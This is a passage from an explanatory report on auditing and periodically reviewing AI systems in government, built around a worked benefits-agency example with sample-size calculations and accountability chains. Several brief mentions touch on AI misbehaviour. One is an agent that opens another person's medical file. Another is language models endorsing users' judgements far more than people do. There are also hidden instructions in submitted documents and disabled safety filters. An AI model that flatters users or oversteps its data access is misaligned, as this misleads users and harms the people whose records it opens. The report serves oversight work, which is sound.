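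### New York City's yearly audits

New York City has tried the fixed yearly interval that the US federal memorandum dropped. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool recommends 20% of women and 25% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8.

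Few audits have appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. *Null Compliance*, a study cited in *Applied and Filtered* (2026), found that about 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that gives equal weight to the tool's score and an interview could conclude that it needs no audit. The federal argument over "principal basis" leaves a similar gap.

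The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper, city staff reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city's reviewers missed 16 of them.

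The true miss rate could be lower, because these were only potential violations. Both groups also read documents, so neither would have noticed a biased tool with a well-written audit. Even so, without the second review, the city's record of 32 completed reviews would have been very misleading.

The city's reviewers didn't follow their department's enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, though both were available to them. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The test calls were a real-world version of planting errors. With so many calls misrouted, a low number of complaints would have been weak evidence that applicants were satisfied. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

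Even a thorough bias audit may change nothing, because the law doesn't require an employer to act on a disparity. A single ratio can also hide a disparity. *Applied and Filtered* audited a public employment agency in Barcelona stage by stage and found five disparities that an audit of the overall results missed. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job. A tool filters them down to 300 women and 500 men, then ranks those and recommends 150 from each group. The impact ratio for women is 1.0 for the final recommendations but 0.6 at the filter, where the tool may have rejected many qualified women.

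New York's experience somewhat weakens the case for fixed audit intervals, because outsiders can't tell that an audit is late unless they know which employers have to do one.

City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a follow-up to the comptroller's 2023 audit of New York City agencies. As of April 2026, the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, relied on agencies to report what they used, and left some risk assessments voluntary. A city spokesperson replied that the latest yearly report listed a record number of tools. That is progress, but without a complete list of the tools, nobody can calculate what share of them has been reviewed.

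### What makes monitoring hard

The practitioners whose views Rao and colleagues collected explain some of these gaps. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part in the three workshops, in April and May 2025. For the literature review, Rao and colleagues started with 23 papers and followed citations until they had 87. They define each of their six categories of monitoring with a question, and the benefits agency could answer each one in a different way:

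| Category | Question | Possible check at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Re-decide a sample of claims |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Measure uptime |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, with high-quality outputs? | See how often examiners open the medical file |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Look for hidden instructions in submitted documents |
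| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Compare the model's inputs with current regulations |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Follow what happens to people after a refusal |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which gave more attention to security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors. If so, organisations have little research to help them tell whether examiners read what they sign.

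Many of the obstacles participants described concern methods. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said. Another said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor detected an anomaly, and an alert achieves very little without a plan. A third complained that people ignore the uncertainty in their measurements. The benefits agency would make this mistake if it treated the 7% error rate estimated from 400 claims as exact.

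Participants could also see little of the systems they were supposed to monitor. They couldn't see how outside companies' applications used their data, and vendors added features faster than staff could work out how to monitor them. Some employees use AI through personal accounts, so their employer may not know there is anything to review, and privacy also limits monitoring.

Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of expanding human monitoring as quickly as AI use grows. This is a serious problem for case-level oversight, since an agency that sends twice as many claims through its model needs twice as many examiners to check them all. It matters less for periodic review, because a random sample of 400 claims gives almost the same margin of error whether the agency handles 40,000 or 80,000 claims a month. Small groups would still need their own samples.

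Money, skilled staff and incentives are further obstacles, and the Department of Defense has had trouble with at least two of them. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department's council on responsible AI didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. EconoTimes reports that GAO linked this gap to competing work. In January 2026 the department adopted a strategy that prioritizes speed. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations that it address its staffing needs and define the council's role and how often it meets.

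Bad data can undermine monitoring even where an organisation has people to do it. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Treasury inspector general found the IRS's data on its chatbots' performance unreliable, so the agency couldn't properly judge whether they worked. A dashboard built on the same data would not have revealed this. The case supports human review, but the people who found the problem were outside auditors whose job is to look for faults, and their reports can't show how often an agency's data are sound.

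The workshops can't show how common these obstacles are either. Rao and colleagues counted comments and papers, not organisations, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring probably care about it more than most. Their report is better evidence of what experienced people still find difficult.

Rao and colleagues leave open how often to monitor and how to balance automated with human-validated monitoring. The hospital figures can't settle either question because they group models that someone examines every week with models that send reports nobody reads. A future survey could separate the two by asking hospitals when a person last examined each model, which cases that person read and what the hospital changed as a result.

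## How a periodic review is carried out

The hypothetical benefits agency could build a full review of its model from procedures that hospitals, auditors and benefit agencies have written down. Few of these procedures come with evidence that they find more failures, so the agency would have to judge many of the steps by the reasoning behind them. Suppose the agency reviews the model every six months, and for the past five months the summarising software has been dropping therapists' notes without the reviewers knowing. This causes 200 wrongful denials a month.

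### Scope and triggers

The review has to cover everything from the application form to the result of an appeal. If reviewers looked only at the model that recommends denials, they could miss this fault, because it lies in the summarising software. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) calls a regular review of this breadth a "health check". It covers the system's purpose, users, setting, metrics and version records, as well as the monitoring and the health checks themselves. It makes sense to include the health checks because a review that missed a fault will probably miss it again unless someone changes the method.

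Reviewers also need to know which version of the system they are reviewing. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* advises hospitals to keep their own record of the version in use rather than depend on the vendor's. If the agency's provider switched to a new language model in March, reviewers should sample claims from before and after the switch separately.

Some events justify a review before the scheduled date. The same work lists new versions, altered data sources, changes in the population and redesigned workflows. The benefits agency should add new regulations and large changes in the backlog. Not every trigger needs a full review. After the drift alert about the format of medical records, for example, reviewers could read 50 claims in the new format and then decide whether to review further.

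*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) argues that a named person or body outside the team running a system should also be able to trigger a review. At the benefits agency, this could be the appeals office, which sees wrongful denials that the programme's managers may not want to look for.

Between full reviews, the agency can hold shorter ones. *Healthcare AI Governance Needs Post-Launch Control* suggests a standing 30-minute meeting to compare current performance with the baseline from launch. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, treats a quarterly review by a named reviewer as the minimum for clinical AI. In half an hour, people can read a dashboard but hardly any claims, so the short meeting is mainly useful for deciding whether to hold the full review early.

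### Choosing the reviewers

Duke University's health system has one of the better documented review programmes. According to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*, a committee and three subcommittees were overseeing 52 algorithms when Duke's oversight framework appeared. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists one chair for data science and one for quality, and subcommittees for regulation, evaluation and implementation.

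A panel of five could be enough for the benefits agency: a data scientist, a lawyer, the manager of disability claims, an examiner who still decides claims without the AI system's help, and a chair from outside the programme. The manager knows why staff work as they do, but shouldn't choose the cases or write the findings.

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* covers reviews before launch, but its advice on choosing reviewers also applies to periodic reviews. It recommends using experts from outside the department who have had no part in the project, and including both technical and ethical expertise. It also warns that two departments reviewing each other's systems could look biased, since each would have a reason to be lenient. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

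Claimants need a way to be heard as well. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* includes patients among the committee members that published frameworks commonly recommend. But one or two representatives can't speak for everyone, so Liu and Liu propose mapping who is affected:

- List the people whose care, access or work the system may change.
- Trace indirect effects, such as the burden on relatives who support a refused claimant.
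- Look for people who are easily left out because of language, disability, poor internet access or where they live.
- Publish the list, with reasons for who is on it, and invite corrections.

For the benefits model, the people most easily left out are those who were refused and never appealed. The panel could telephone a random 50 of them, although the most unwell may not answer. For high-impact systems that people can't avoid, Liu and Liu would go further and give representatives formal power to demand reconsideration or pause the system. They acknowledge that their proposals still need testing.

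### Evidence beyond the dashboard

The panel starts with the documents. Duke University's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024), a template for tools already in use, asks for a current monitoring report, a check of the charts of a small, representative group of patients, and a record of changes to the tool's inputs, interface or thresholds. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework*, which GAO still used in 2026 in its work on veterans' disability benefits, tells auditors to collect the software and run test cases through it themselves. This matters because an organisation's description of its own model may be wrong, as the Dutch regulator discovered.

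Interviews can then show how people use the system in practice. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) lists questions for managers, including "What would cause you to shut the AI system down?" If nobody at the agency can answer, that is an important finding for the panel.

The other evidence comes from claims and from outside the agency:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
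|---|---|---|
| Random claims | How common each kind of error is | Very rare failures |
| Claims near the cutoff for denial | Whether the cutoff is in a sensible place | Errors the model makes confidently |
| Complaints | Problems nobody thought to measure | People who don't complain |
| Successful appeals | Patterns among wrongful denials | People who never appealed |
| Staff overrides | What examiners know that the model doesn't | Errors that examiners accept |
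| Changes in law | Inputs or rules that are no longer lawful | Faults that have nothing to do with the law |

*Evaluation and Monitoring* notes that frequent overrides could mean that the model is inaccurate, or that it is accurate but presents its advice to staff in an unhelpful form. Very few overrides can also be a bad sign. The consultancy BCG suggests comparing the share of outputs that staff reject with the error rate from testing. If the benefits model is wrong on 7% of claims and examiners overrule it on 2%, they are catching at most two-sevenths of its errors, and fewer if some of their overrides are mistaken. The panel has to read the overridden claims to find out whether any were.

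### Why some claims must be random

Reading the most suspicious claims first seems efficient. Participants in Faas and colleagues' grading workshops also preferred targeted checks, including checks in areas where the AI was known to be weak.

This approach can miss a case like the missing notes. If the recommendation model doesn't receive the notes either, its input contains almost no evidence of illness, and it recommends denial with high confidence. The claim is then nowhere near the cutoff. An LLM judge may pass the summary because everything in it is true, and the examiner signs. Neither the automated scores nor the people involved have flagged the claim as doubtful, so a sample of doubtful claims will not include it. Reviewers therefore have to draw some claims at random, regardless of their automated scores.

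*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) makes the same point with an invented conference where three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 papers. The organisers can learn a lot about the 200 by asking experts to read them, but they have to audit the other 800 to find out how many good papers the AI reviewers missed. If at least 150 of those 800 are good, a random sample of 192 should contain about 36 or more good papers.

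*TensorBound* (2026) collects reports of a particular kind of fault in software that runs AI models. People read 600 of the records that its initial filter had excluded and found four real faults, which implies about 45 among all the excluded records. The 600 came in three samples of 200, which contained zero, three and one. If the researchers had stopped after the first sample, they might have concluded that the filter missed nothing.

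Estimating how common an error is also requires a random sample, since suspicious claims, like appealed ones, aren't typical. The Social Security Administration (SSA) separates measuring accuracy from finding errors, according to its *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026). Its ongoing quality assurance reviews measure each office's accuracy. For its targeted denial reviews, a predictive model picks claims with features that often go with mistakes. Offices must correct any errors these targeted reviews find, but the errors don't count against their accuracy score.

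SSA's other reviews focus more on approvals than denials. The law requires it to review at least half of certain approvals before they take effect, whereas targeted reviews of denials are discretionary. An agency that copied this balance would be much better at finding mistaken approvals than mistaken denials, so the benefits panel should read plenty of denials.

### How many claims to read

If a failure affects a share p of claims, the chance that one random claim is unaffected is 1 − p, and the chance that n random claims are all unaffected is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one affected claim, this has to fall to 5%:

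(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The missing notes cause 200 wrongful denials among 40,000 claims a month, so p is 0.5% and n is 598. When failures are rare, dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same n.

This assumes that reviewers recognise the failure whenever they see it. If they recognise only 60% of affected claims, the share they can find drops from 0.5% to 0.3%, and they need 998 claims. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 333 hours. The table shows how quickly the work grows as failures become rarer:

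| Share of claims affected | Claims needed, all failures recognised | Claims needed, 60% recognised | Hours at 60%, 20 minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 33 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 166 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 | 333 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 1,664 |

A failure that affects one claim in 1,000 still harms 40 people a month at this agency, but looking for it by reading randomly chosen claims would take one person more than ten months. To find failures this rare, the agency has to rely more on complaints, appeals and automated checks.

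Even 998 claims may be too few for the panel to understand a failure. They would contain about 50 wrong recommendations, only five of them due to missing notes. A reviewer who recognises one of the five might dismiss it as an isolated mistake. The panel would need to review about 2,100 claims to have a 95% chance of recognising at least three errors due to missing notes.

Reviewers can read fewer claims by sampling only from the 18,000 denials that the model recommends each month. All 200 wrongful denials are among these, so p rises to 1.1% and the sample shrinks from 998 claims to 448. However, the panel could not find wrongful approvals in that sample.

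A good clue helps far more. Suppose a therapist complains that the agency ignores her notes, the panel looks up the 800 files a month that combine scanned notes with structured hospital records, and a quarter of those claims are wrong. Reviewers who recognise 60% of the errors then need to read only 19 files, which takes a little over six hours. This is the best reason to read complaints and interview people before drawing the sample.

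Some groups are too small for these methods. A rare illness with a dozen claims a month produces only 72 between reviews. The panel can read all 72, but if it finds three errors, the underlying error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%, so the panel couldn't tell whether it is above or below the average of 7%. The panel could combine several years of claims, or ask a specialist whether the reasons for the decisions make medical sense.

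A review that finds no failures does not rule out a harmful fault. Even if reviewers recognise every failure in the claims they check, 598 claims without a failure are compatible with a fault that harms nearly 200 people a month.

### How to read a claim

The reviewer opens the original file, decides the claim and writes down the reasons before seeing the summary, the recommendation or what the examiner did. If the decisions differ, the reviewer works out where the process went wrong.

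SSA's *Quality Review Process* (2026) covers decisions made by people, but its rules are also useful for periodic reviews of AI systems. Reviewers have to open every document in the file and check whether the evidence and the regulations support the decision. They can consult a doctor or psychologist, whose assessment stays on file even if the reviewer disagrees with it. In that case, the file also includes the reviewer's reasons. Reviewers then grade any deficiency. The most serious could reverse the decision, less serious ones could change the period of disability, and technical ones affect neither.

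SSA also distinguishes a decision that contradicts the evidence from one made without enough evidence. Reviewers of an AI system need another category, for evidence that was in the file but never reached the model or the examiner. Without it, they might blame an examiner for a software error and fail to fix the software.

SSA's reviewers aren't supposed to decide the claim afresh and substitute their own judgement. This treats offices fairly, since competent examiners can disagree about a borderline claim. But a reviewer who starts with the existing decision and asks whether it is defensible may accept it too easily. The panel can get the benefits of both approaches by deciding claims afresh and then recording whether each disagreement with the original decision is a clear error or a difference of opinion.

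Sometimes even the complete file doesn't contain what reviewers need. In the SNAP food assistance programme, state auditors re-examine a random sample of households every month. As *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* explains, they interview the household again and collect new information, because an undisclosed job may not appear in the documents. The benefits panel could likewise interview perhaps 50 denied claimants and ask whether the agency ever received their most important evidence, which neither software nor a careful reader could discover from the file alone.

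### Three answers and a decision

Suppose the panel finds that three claims in its random sample have missing notes and that 40 of 100 successful appeals depended on a letter from a therapist. A data scientist traces both findings to the same fault. The panel can now answer the three questions about the system's purpose, acceptability and lawfulness.

GAO wants agencies to review a system's purpose by asking whether it is still needed and how it compares with the alternatives. It gives the example of a system trained on 2019 traffic data, which might have been useless during the pandemic in 2020. The benefits panel compares how long eligible people wait for money with and without the model, including those who have to appeal. It also asks who chose the 8% limit on errors, and why. Liu and Liu use the term "unclaimed decision" for a consequential choice that nobody takes responsibility for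 justifying. A limit that an engineer picked before launch could easily be one.

To assess acceptability, the panel records what claimants objected to and how it responds to each objection. It can't decide acceptability by majority vote, because most claimants might be happy with a faster system that treats a minority badly. Liu and Liu argue that majority support cannot waive protections against discrimination.

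To check lawfulness, the lawyer compares the model's inputs and the reasons given in refusal letters with every relevant rule that has changed since the last review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* similarly requires departments to carry out scheduled checks that outcomes comply with the laws governing their programmes.

The panel must then recommend whether the agency should keep using the system, change it, restrict it or stop using it. *Evaluation and Monitoring* advises writing down the grounds for switching off a tool before it is launched, including a minimum level of performance and a limit on differences between groups. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* gives public health agencies similar advice about retraining and suspension. Such limits are much easier to agree on before staff depend on the tool.

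Continuing to use a tool should also require an active decision. Under the approach in *Evaluation and Monitoring*, someone has to reauthorise it at each review, so it doesn't keep running just because nobody objected.

In this example, restricting the system seems best. Until the provider fixes the software, the agency sends every file with both scanned notes and structured records to staff for a full examination. That adds 800 claims a month to the 12,000 they already examine, or about 7%. If the panel couldn't tell which files were affected, it would have to advise the agency to stop using the model to recommend any denials.

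The agency also has a duty to the roughly 1,000 people it has already refused after five months. It can list the roughly 4,000 files with both kinds of records and reopen those that ended in denial, without waiting for anyone to appeal.

### From findings to measurements

Once reviewers have found a fault, software should check for it automatically. In this case, a simple page count can raise an alert whenever scans go missing before they reach the summariser. Duke University's template includes a request for an updated monitoring plan, where the new check can be added.

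The agency should also keep some of the faulty files as a permanent test. Badagi and colleagues recommend testing every change to an AI system against a maintained set of known cases, because a change that improves 90% of answers may make the other 10% worse. Before using each new version of the summariser, the agency could run 50 old files with therapists' notes through it.

These additions let the next panel spend its time on something else. It still has to check that the new alert works, which it can do by removing a few pages from a test file. Some findings can't be turned into measurements. Software can count how many denials depend on gaps in medical treatment, but the panel still has to decide whether it is fair to base denials on them.

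### Safeguards against a weak review

Everything described so far depends on reviewers noticing errors, and experiments on automation bias give good reason to worry that they may not. Four safeguards are often suggested, some with much more evidence than others.

Judging a claim before seeing the AI's answer takes little effort, but reviewers may still change their minds once they see it, as doctors in one experiment did when the AI cited sources. The panel should therefore count disagreements using the reviewers' first answers, which the AI can't have influenced.

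Reviewers should also record their answers before discussing them, as those in *TensorBound* did. The *TensorBound* reviewers agreed on 97.5% to 99.5% of the records in each sample, though high agreement is easy to reach when faults are as rare as they were in those samples.

Double reading, where two people read the same claim separately, catches more failures per claim. If each recognises 60% and their errors are independent, together they recognise 84%. The panel then needs 712 claims instead of 998, but two people read each one, so the number of readings rises from 998 to 1,424. Having each person read different claims is therefore better for finding an unknown failure. Double reading makes more sense when claims are scarce, as with the rare illness.

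It can also show how much reviewers miss. Suppose two reviewers both find 18 errors, and each finds another 12 that the other missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* uses a formula that estimates how many they both missed:

12 × 12 / 18 = 8

If the same errors tend to be hard for both reviewers, the true number is higher, so eight is best treated as a minimum.

Planted errors measure more directly how often reviewers catch mistakes. BCG recommends using them occasionally and says that telling reviewers when they miss one is often sufficient to keep them careful, but gives no data. Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement, though a small test is imprecise. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. Depending on that rate, the panel would need between about 810 and 1,300 claims to look for a failure that affects 0.5% of them.

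*Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests recording how much reviewers look up. In its experiment, an AI reviewer checked drafts with planted errors against companies' financial statements. It caught none without looking anything up, 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The experiment used one AI model and a task where nine look-ups covered everything, so it is weak evidence about people reading 1,000-page files. Still, a log of the documents each reviewer opened would show if nobody had opened any.

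BCG argues that managers with efficiency targets pressure staff to review quickly, and that companies should include review time when they calculate whether an AI system is worth buying. The case for protecting that time is mostly common sense. A reviewer seems unlikely to find missing pages in a few seconds, but there is little direct evidence on how much extra time helps. The agency could test this by giving some reviewers 20 minutes and others 40 for claims with the same planted errors.

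### What a review costs

The panel might read 400 claims chosen for a reason, such as a successful appeal or an overridden recommendation, in addition to its 998 random ones. Reading all 1,398 claims takes about 466 hours at 20 minutes each. Interviews, legal work and meetings add 134 hours, for a total of 600. The agency's 70 examiners work 67,200 hours in six months, so the review takes the equivalent of 0.9% of their time.

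Twenty minutes per claim is optimistic, because even the 24 minutes that examiners have is too little to review a long file independently. If each claim takes an hour, the review needs about 1,530 hours, or 2.3% of examiners' time. In SNAP, experienced staff needed under five minutes to check only a household's income and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check, but those files are much simpler.

The benefit depends on how often a review finds something. If this review ends a fault that would otherwise have lasted another six months, it spares 1,200 people a wrongful denial and takes half an hour of staff time for each of them. If only one review in 20 finds a fault like this, the staff time rises to ten hours for each person spared, or about 25 hours if claims take an hour to read. That still seems worthwhile when a wrongful denial can leave someone without income for more than a year. Reviews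 would be harder to justify for a system whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

The panel can also spend less time. Reading 100 successful appeals takes about 33 hours, and in this example the appeals alone would probably have exposed the fault. It makes sense to start with appeals and complaints, and to use the random sample to look for failures that nobody has complained about.

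The agency's senior examiners already re-decide 400 random claims a month, or 2,400 between reviews, but the agency uses the results only to calculate an error rate. If the examiners read the original files and record the reason for each disagreement, these claims can largely replace the panel's random sample. They would include about 17 wrongful denials due to missing notes, and the panel could concentrate on the roughly 168 claims where the examiners disagreed with the model.

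AI can make the targeted part cheaper too. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, checking cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI that points to specific discrepancies. This result came from a simulation that assumed staff checking an AI flag work twice as fast and succeed more often than staff searching without one, but the combined approach stayed cheaper across a wide range of other assumptions. AI flags can't replace randomly selected claims, though, because reviewers use those to find errors the AI doesn't flag.

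### When the system is an agent

Suppose the agency replaces the summariser with an AI agent that requests missing records, emails clinics and drafts the decision, taking 300 recorded steps per claim. Reviewers can no longer judge the system by its final answer alone. Badagi and colleagues point out that an agent can reach a correct answer by an incorrect route, which may fail next time. For example, the agent might approve an eligible claimant after reading someone else's medical file, and only the record of its actions would show the mistake.

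Reading the whole record is slow. At ten seconds a step, 300 steps take 50 minutes, so 998 claims would take about 830 hours. Reading a random tenth of each record doesn't reduce the work if a failure is visible in only one step, because a reviewer who reads 30 of the 300 steps has a 10% chance of seeing it. Assuming reviewers recognise every failure they see, the panel would need 5,990 claims instead of 598 to look for a failure that affects 0.5% of them, and would read about 180,000 steps either way.

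Choosing steps by their consequences works better. Reviewers can read every step where the agent sends a message, changes a record or opens someone else's file, and let software search the rest. They should still read some complete records, chosen at random, because a harmful action may look reasonable to a reviewer who hasn't seen what the agent ignored 200 steps earlier. In the sample-size formula, each claim counts once, however many steps its record contains.

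An agency that uses AI agents may also gradually stop understanding its own process. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a test for this in companies that develop AI. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, which could involve hundreds of agents running at once, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, that work would stop until they could.

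Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of such an audit to make people pay more attention, but they haven't shown that it does. The benefits panel could try a small version by asking the agent's managers to explain how it handled ten randomly chosen claims, including why it contacted one clinic and not another. A manager who can't explain any of them has no basis for saying that the system is working, though even a manager who understands the agent might overlook its errors.

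## Who answers for the review and its findings

The benefits agency's panel has found that the summarising software drops therapists' notes, and has recommended that staff examine the affected files themselves until the provider fixes the software. But the panel can only recommend, and the agency will wrongly refuse another 200 people every month until somebody with authority acts.

### From the finding to the repair

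The finding goes first to the system's owner, the manager of disability claims, who has to accept or dispute it. It then goes to the head of disability claims, who signed the risk acceptance. That acceptance covered only the risks the agency knew about at the time, not the missing notes, so the head has to decide again whether the model may keep running and on what conditions.

The provider then gets a deadline for the repair, and internal auditors check that it works. If the manager disputes the finding or the provider misses the deadline, the head of the agency, or the board in a company, settles the matter. The agency also has to tell the public and the people it refused, some of whom may go to a regulator or a court.

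Each of these people should leave a dated record, so that an outsider can see where a finding got stuck:

| Who answers | For what | Record that would show a break |
|---|---|---|
| Review panel | Reporting the fault and the likely harm | Draft and final findings, with the claims read |
| Manager of disability claims | Accepting or disputing the finding | Written reply |
| Head of disability claims | Restricting the model or letting it run | New signed decision with an expiry date |
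| Provider | Repairing the software | Version number and results on old files |
| Internal auditors | Checking the repair | Results of their own test |
| Head of the agency, or a board | Disputes and missed deadlines | Minutes of the decision |
| Agency's public office | Telling claimants and the public | Published notice, copies of letters |

Suppose each of five people holds the finding for three weeks before anyone restricts the model. In those 15 weeks the agency wrongly refuses about 700 people. It could avoid most of these refusals by letting the panel restrict a system for 14 days while the head decides. The restriction adds 800 examinations a month, or four for each wrongful refusal it prevents. The panel might be wrong, and staff would then have examined hundreds of files unnecessarily. But even if the panel had only a one-in-four chance of being right, the agency would expect to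 prevent one wrongful refusal for every 16 extra examinations, which seems reasonable for a two-week restriction.

Restricting the model first also makes a late repair less harmful. If the provider promises a new version in 30 days and delivers it in 90, the delay means 1,600 extra examinations for an agency that restricted the model, and another 400 people wrongly refused by an agency that left it running.

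A repair does nothing for the roughly 1,000 people the agency has already refused. The agency should give their cases a separate deadline, because otherwise it may close the finding on the day the new version arrives.

### Where findings get stuck

In the deployed systems with the best public records, oversight mostly failed after somebody had noticed a problem. The University of Michigan's hospital kept its sepsis alarm for years after its own researchers had shown how much sepsis it missed. OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o even though its testers had doubts about it.

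OpenAI may be a more recent example. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody has counted how often this happens, and findings that lead to a quick repair rarely make the news. Still, an organisation that wants to improve its reviews should probably look at what happened to its old findings before it hires more reviewers.

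An auditor can start with the dates in the register and look for findings without a reply, deadlines that moved several times and repairs that nobody tested. A finding that somebody softened before it reached the register is harder to spot. For that, the auditor needs the reviewers' drafts, and it would be a bad sign if "the software loses medical evidence" in a draft had become "opportunities exist to improve document handling" in the register.

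Publication helps only if people notice what matters. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and most coverage led on the company's higher estimate of the risk from misalignment, or models acting against their developers' intentions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to the disclosure that, for eleven months, the filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons had not covered those chats. Anthropic had disclosed this itself, but in the report's fourth section. A benefits agency could make the same mistake by announcing "a document-handling issue" in an annual report. If a notice said that the software had lost therapy notes, a therapist would be much more likely to recognise that her own patients were affected.

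### Green's objection to human oversight

The chain described so far gives everyone a clear duty, but critics of human oversight think that policies like these often let the people who chose a bad tool avoid responsibility for it.

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, so the policies give agencies a false sense of security and make faulty or controversial algorithms look legitimate. Vendors and agencies can then avoid answering for the harm by pointing to the person who was supposed to stop it.

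The first claim has held up well. Later experiments found that doctors followed planted errors, and that recruiters and bankers followed a discriminatory model as often as a fair one. Green also says in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Not all the evidence supports the claim, though. Screeners on Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline compensated for many wrong scores, but they had access to the original records and years of experience without the tool.

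The second claim is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would have done without the policy. A benefits agency with a 200-day backlog might have adopted the model anyway, with no examiner looking at its recommendations. In that case, even weak oversight would be an improvement. But the Office of Personnel Management's narrow reading of "principal basis" comes close to what Green warned about. An official's review of each case can exempt a hiring tool from periodic review, so applicants lose both protections if the official's review is poor.

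Green is mostly concerned with people who oversee an algorithm's decisions, but the objection could also apply to periodic review. A panel that can spend weeks on a system has a better chance of finding its faults than an examiner with 24 minutes, yet a superficial review could legitimise a bad system even more effectively than an examiner's signature. An agency that says "independent experts reviewed the model in June" will convince more people than one that says "an examiner signed your letter", even if the experts only read the dashboard.

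### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The phrase refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disengaged after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes.

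The examiners at the benefits agency are in this position. Over five months, the 70 examiners sign about 1,000 refusals that are wrong because of the missing notes, or roughly 14 each. A manager who looks at one examiner's record will see that the examiner refused 14 people with depression despite strong evidence in their files. The manager might order retraining or impose a harsher penalty. Only someone who compares all 70 examiners will see that they made the same mistake at the same time, which suggests that something other than the examiners caused it.

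Reviewers can also be blamed for missing a fault when someone else limited what they could check. If the panel reads 598 claims, finds nothing and is later shown to have missed a fault, the head of disability claims can say that the experts approved the model, even though the agency chose how many claims they could read. The panel can protect itself and the public by stating what size of fault it could have missed.

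Operators can still be to blame. An examiner who had an hour for each claim and never opened a file, for example, would deserve some criticism. It seems fair to hold people responsible for what they could have found out and changed. On that basis, most of the responsibility for the missing notes belongs to the provider, which wrote the faulty software, and to the officials who set the schedule of 24 minutes per claim, which the examiners couldn't change.

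### Institutions, relationships and overall accountability

Green proposes moving responsibility from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

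The benefits agency would therefore have to test its examiners before launch, for example by planting errors in 500 summaries and counting how many they caught. If the examiners caught only 20%, the agency could no longer describe their signatures as a safeguard. The test would also make it harder to blame examiners later, because everyone would know from the start how many errors they were likely to miss.

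The main weakness of the proposal is its timing. The missing notes became a serious problem only as structured records spread, which could be years after the public approved the model. Periodic review could fill this gap if the agency had to justify the model again with new evidence each time. A public process also might not reveal a technical fault or protect a small group that most voters don't think about, but it would at least make the agency's leaders answer for choosing to use the model.

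Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, starts from the same evidence that human oversight is unreliable but concludes that oversight depends on the relationships that the professionals using a system have with each other, with its developers and with the people affected. Banks argues that we shouldn't think of it as one person's skill. AI can weaken the relationships between professionals, because a confident answer gives them less reason to ask a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

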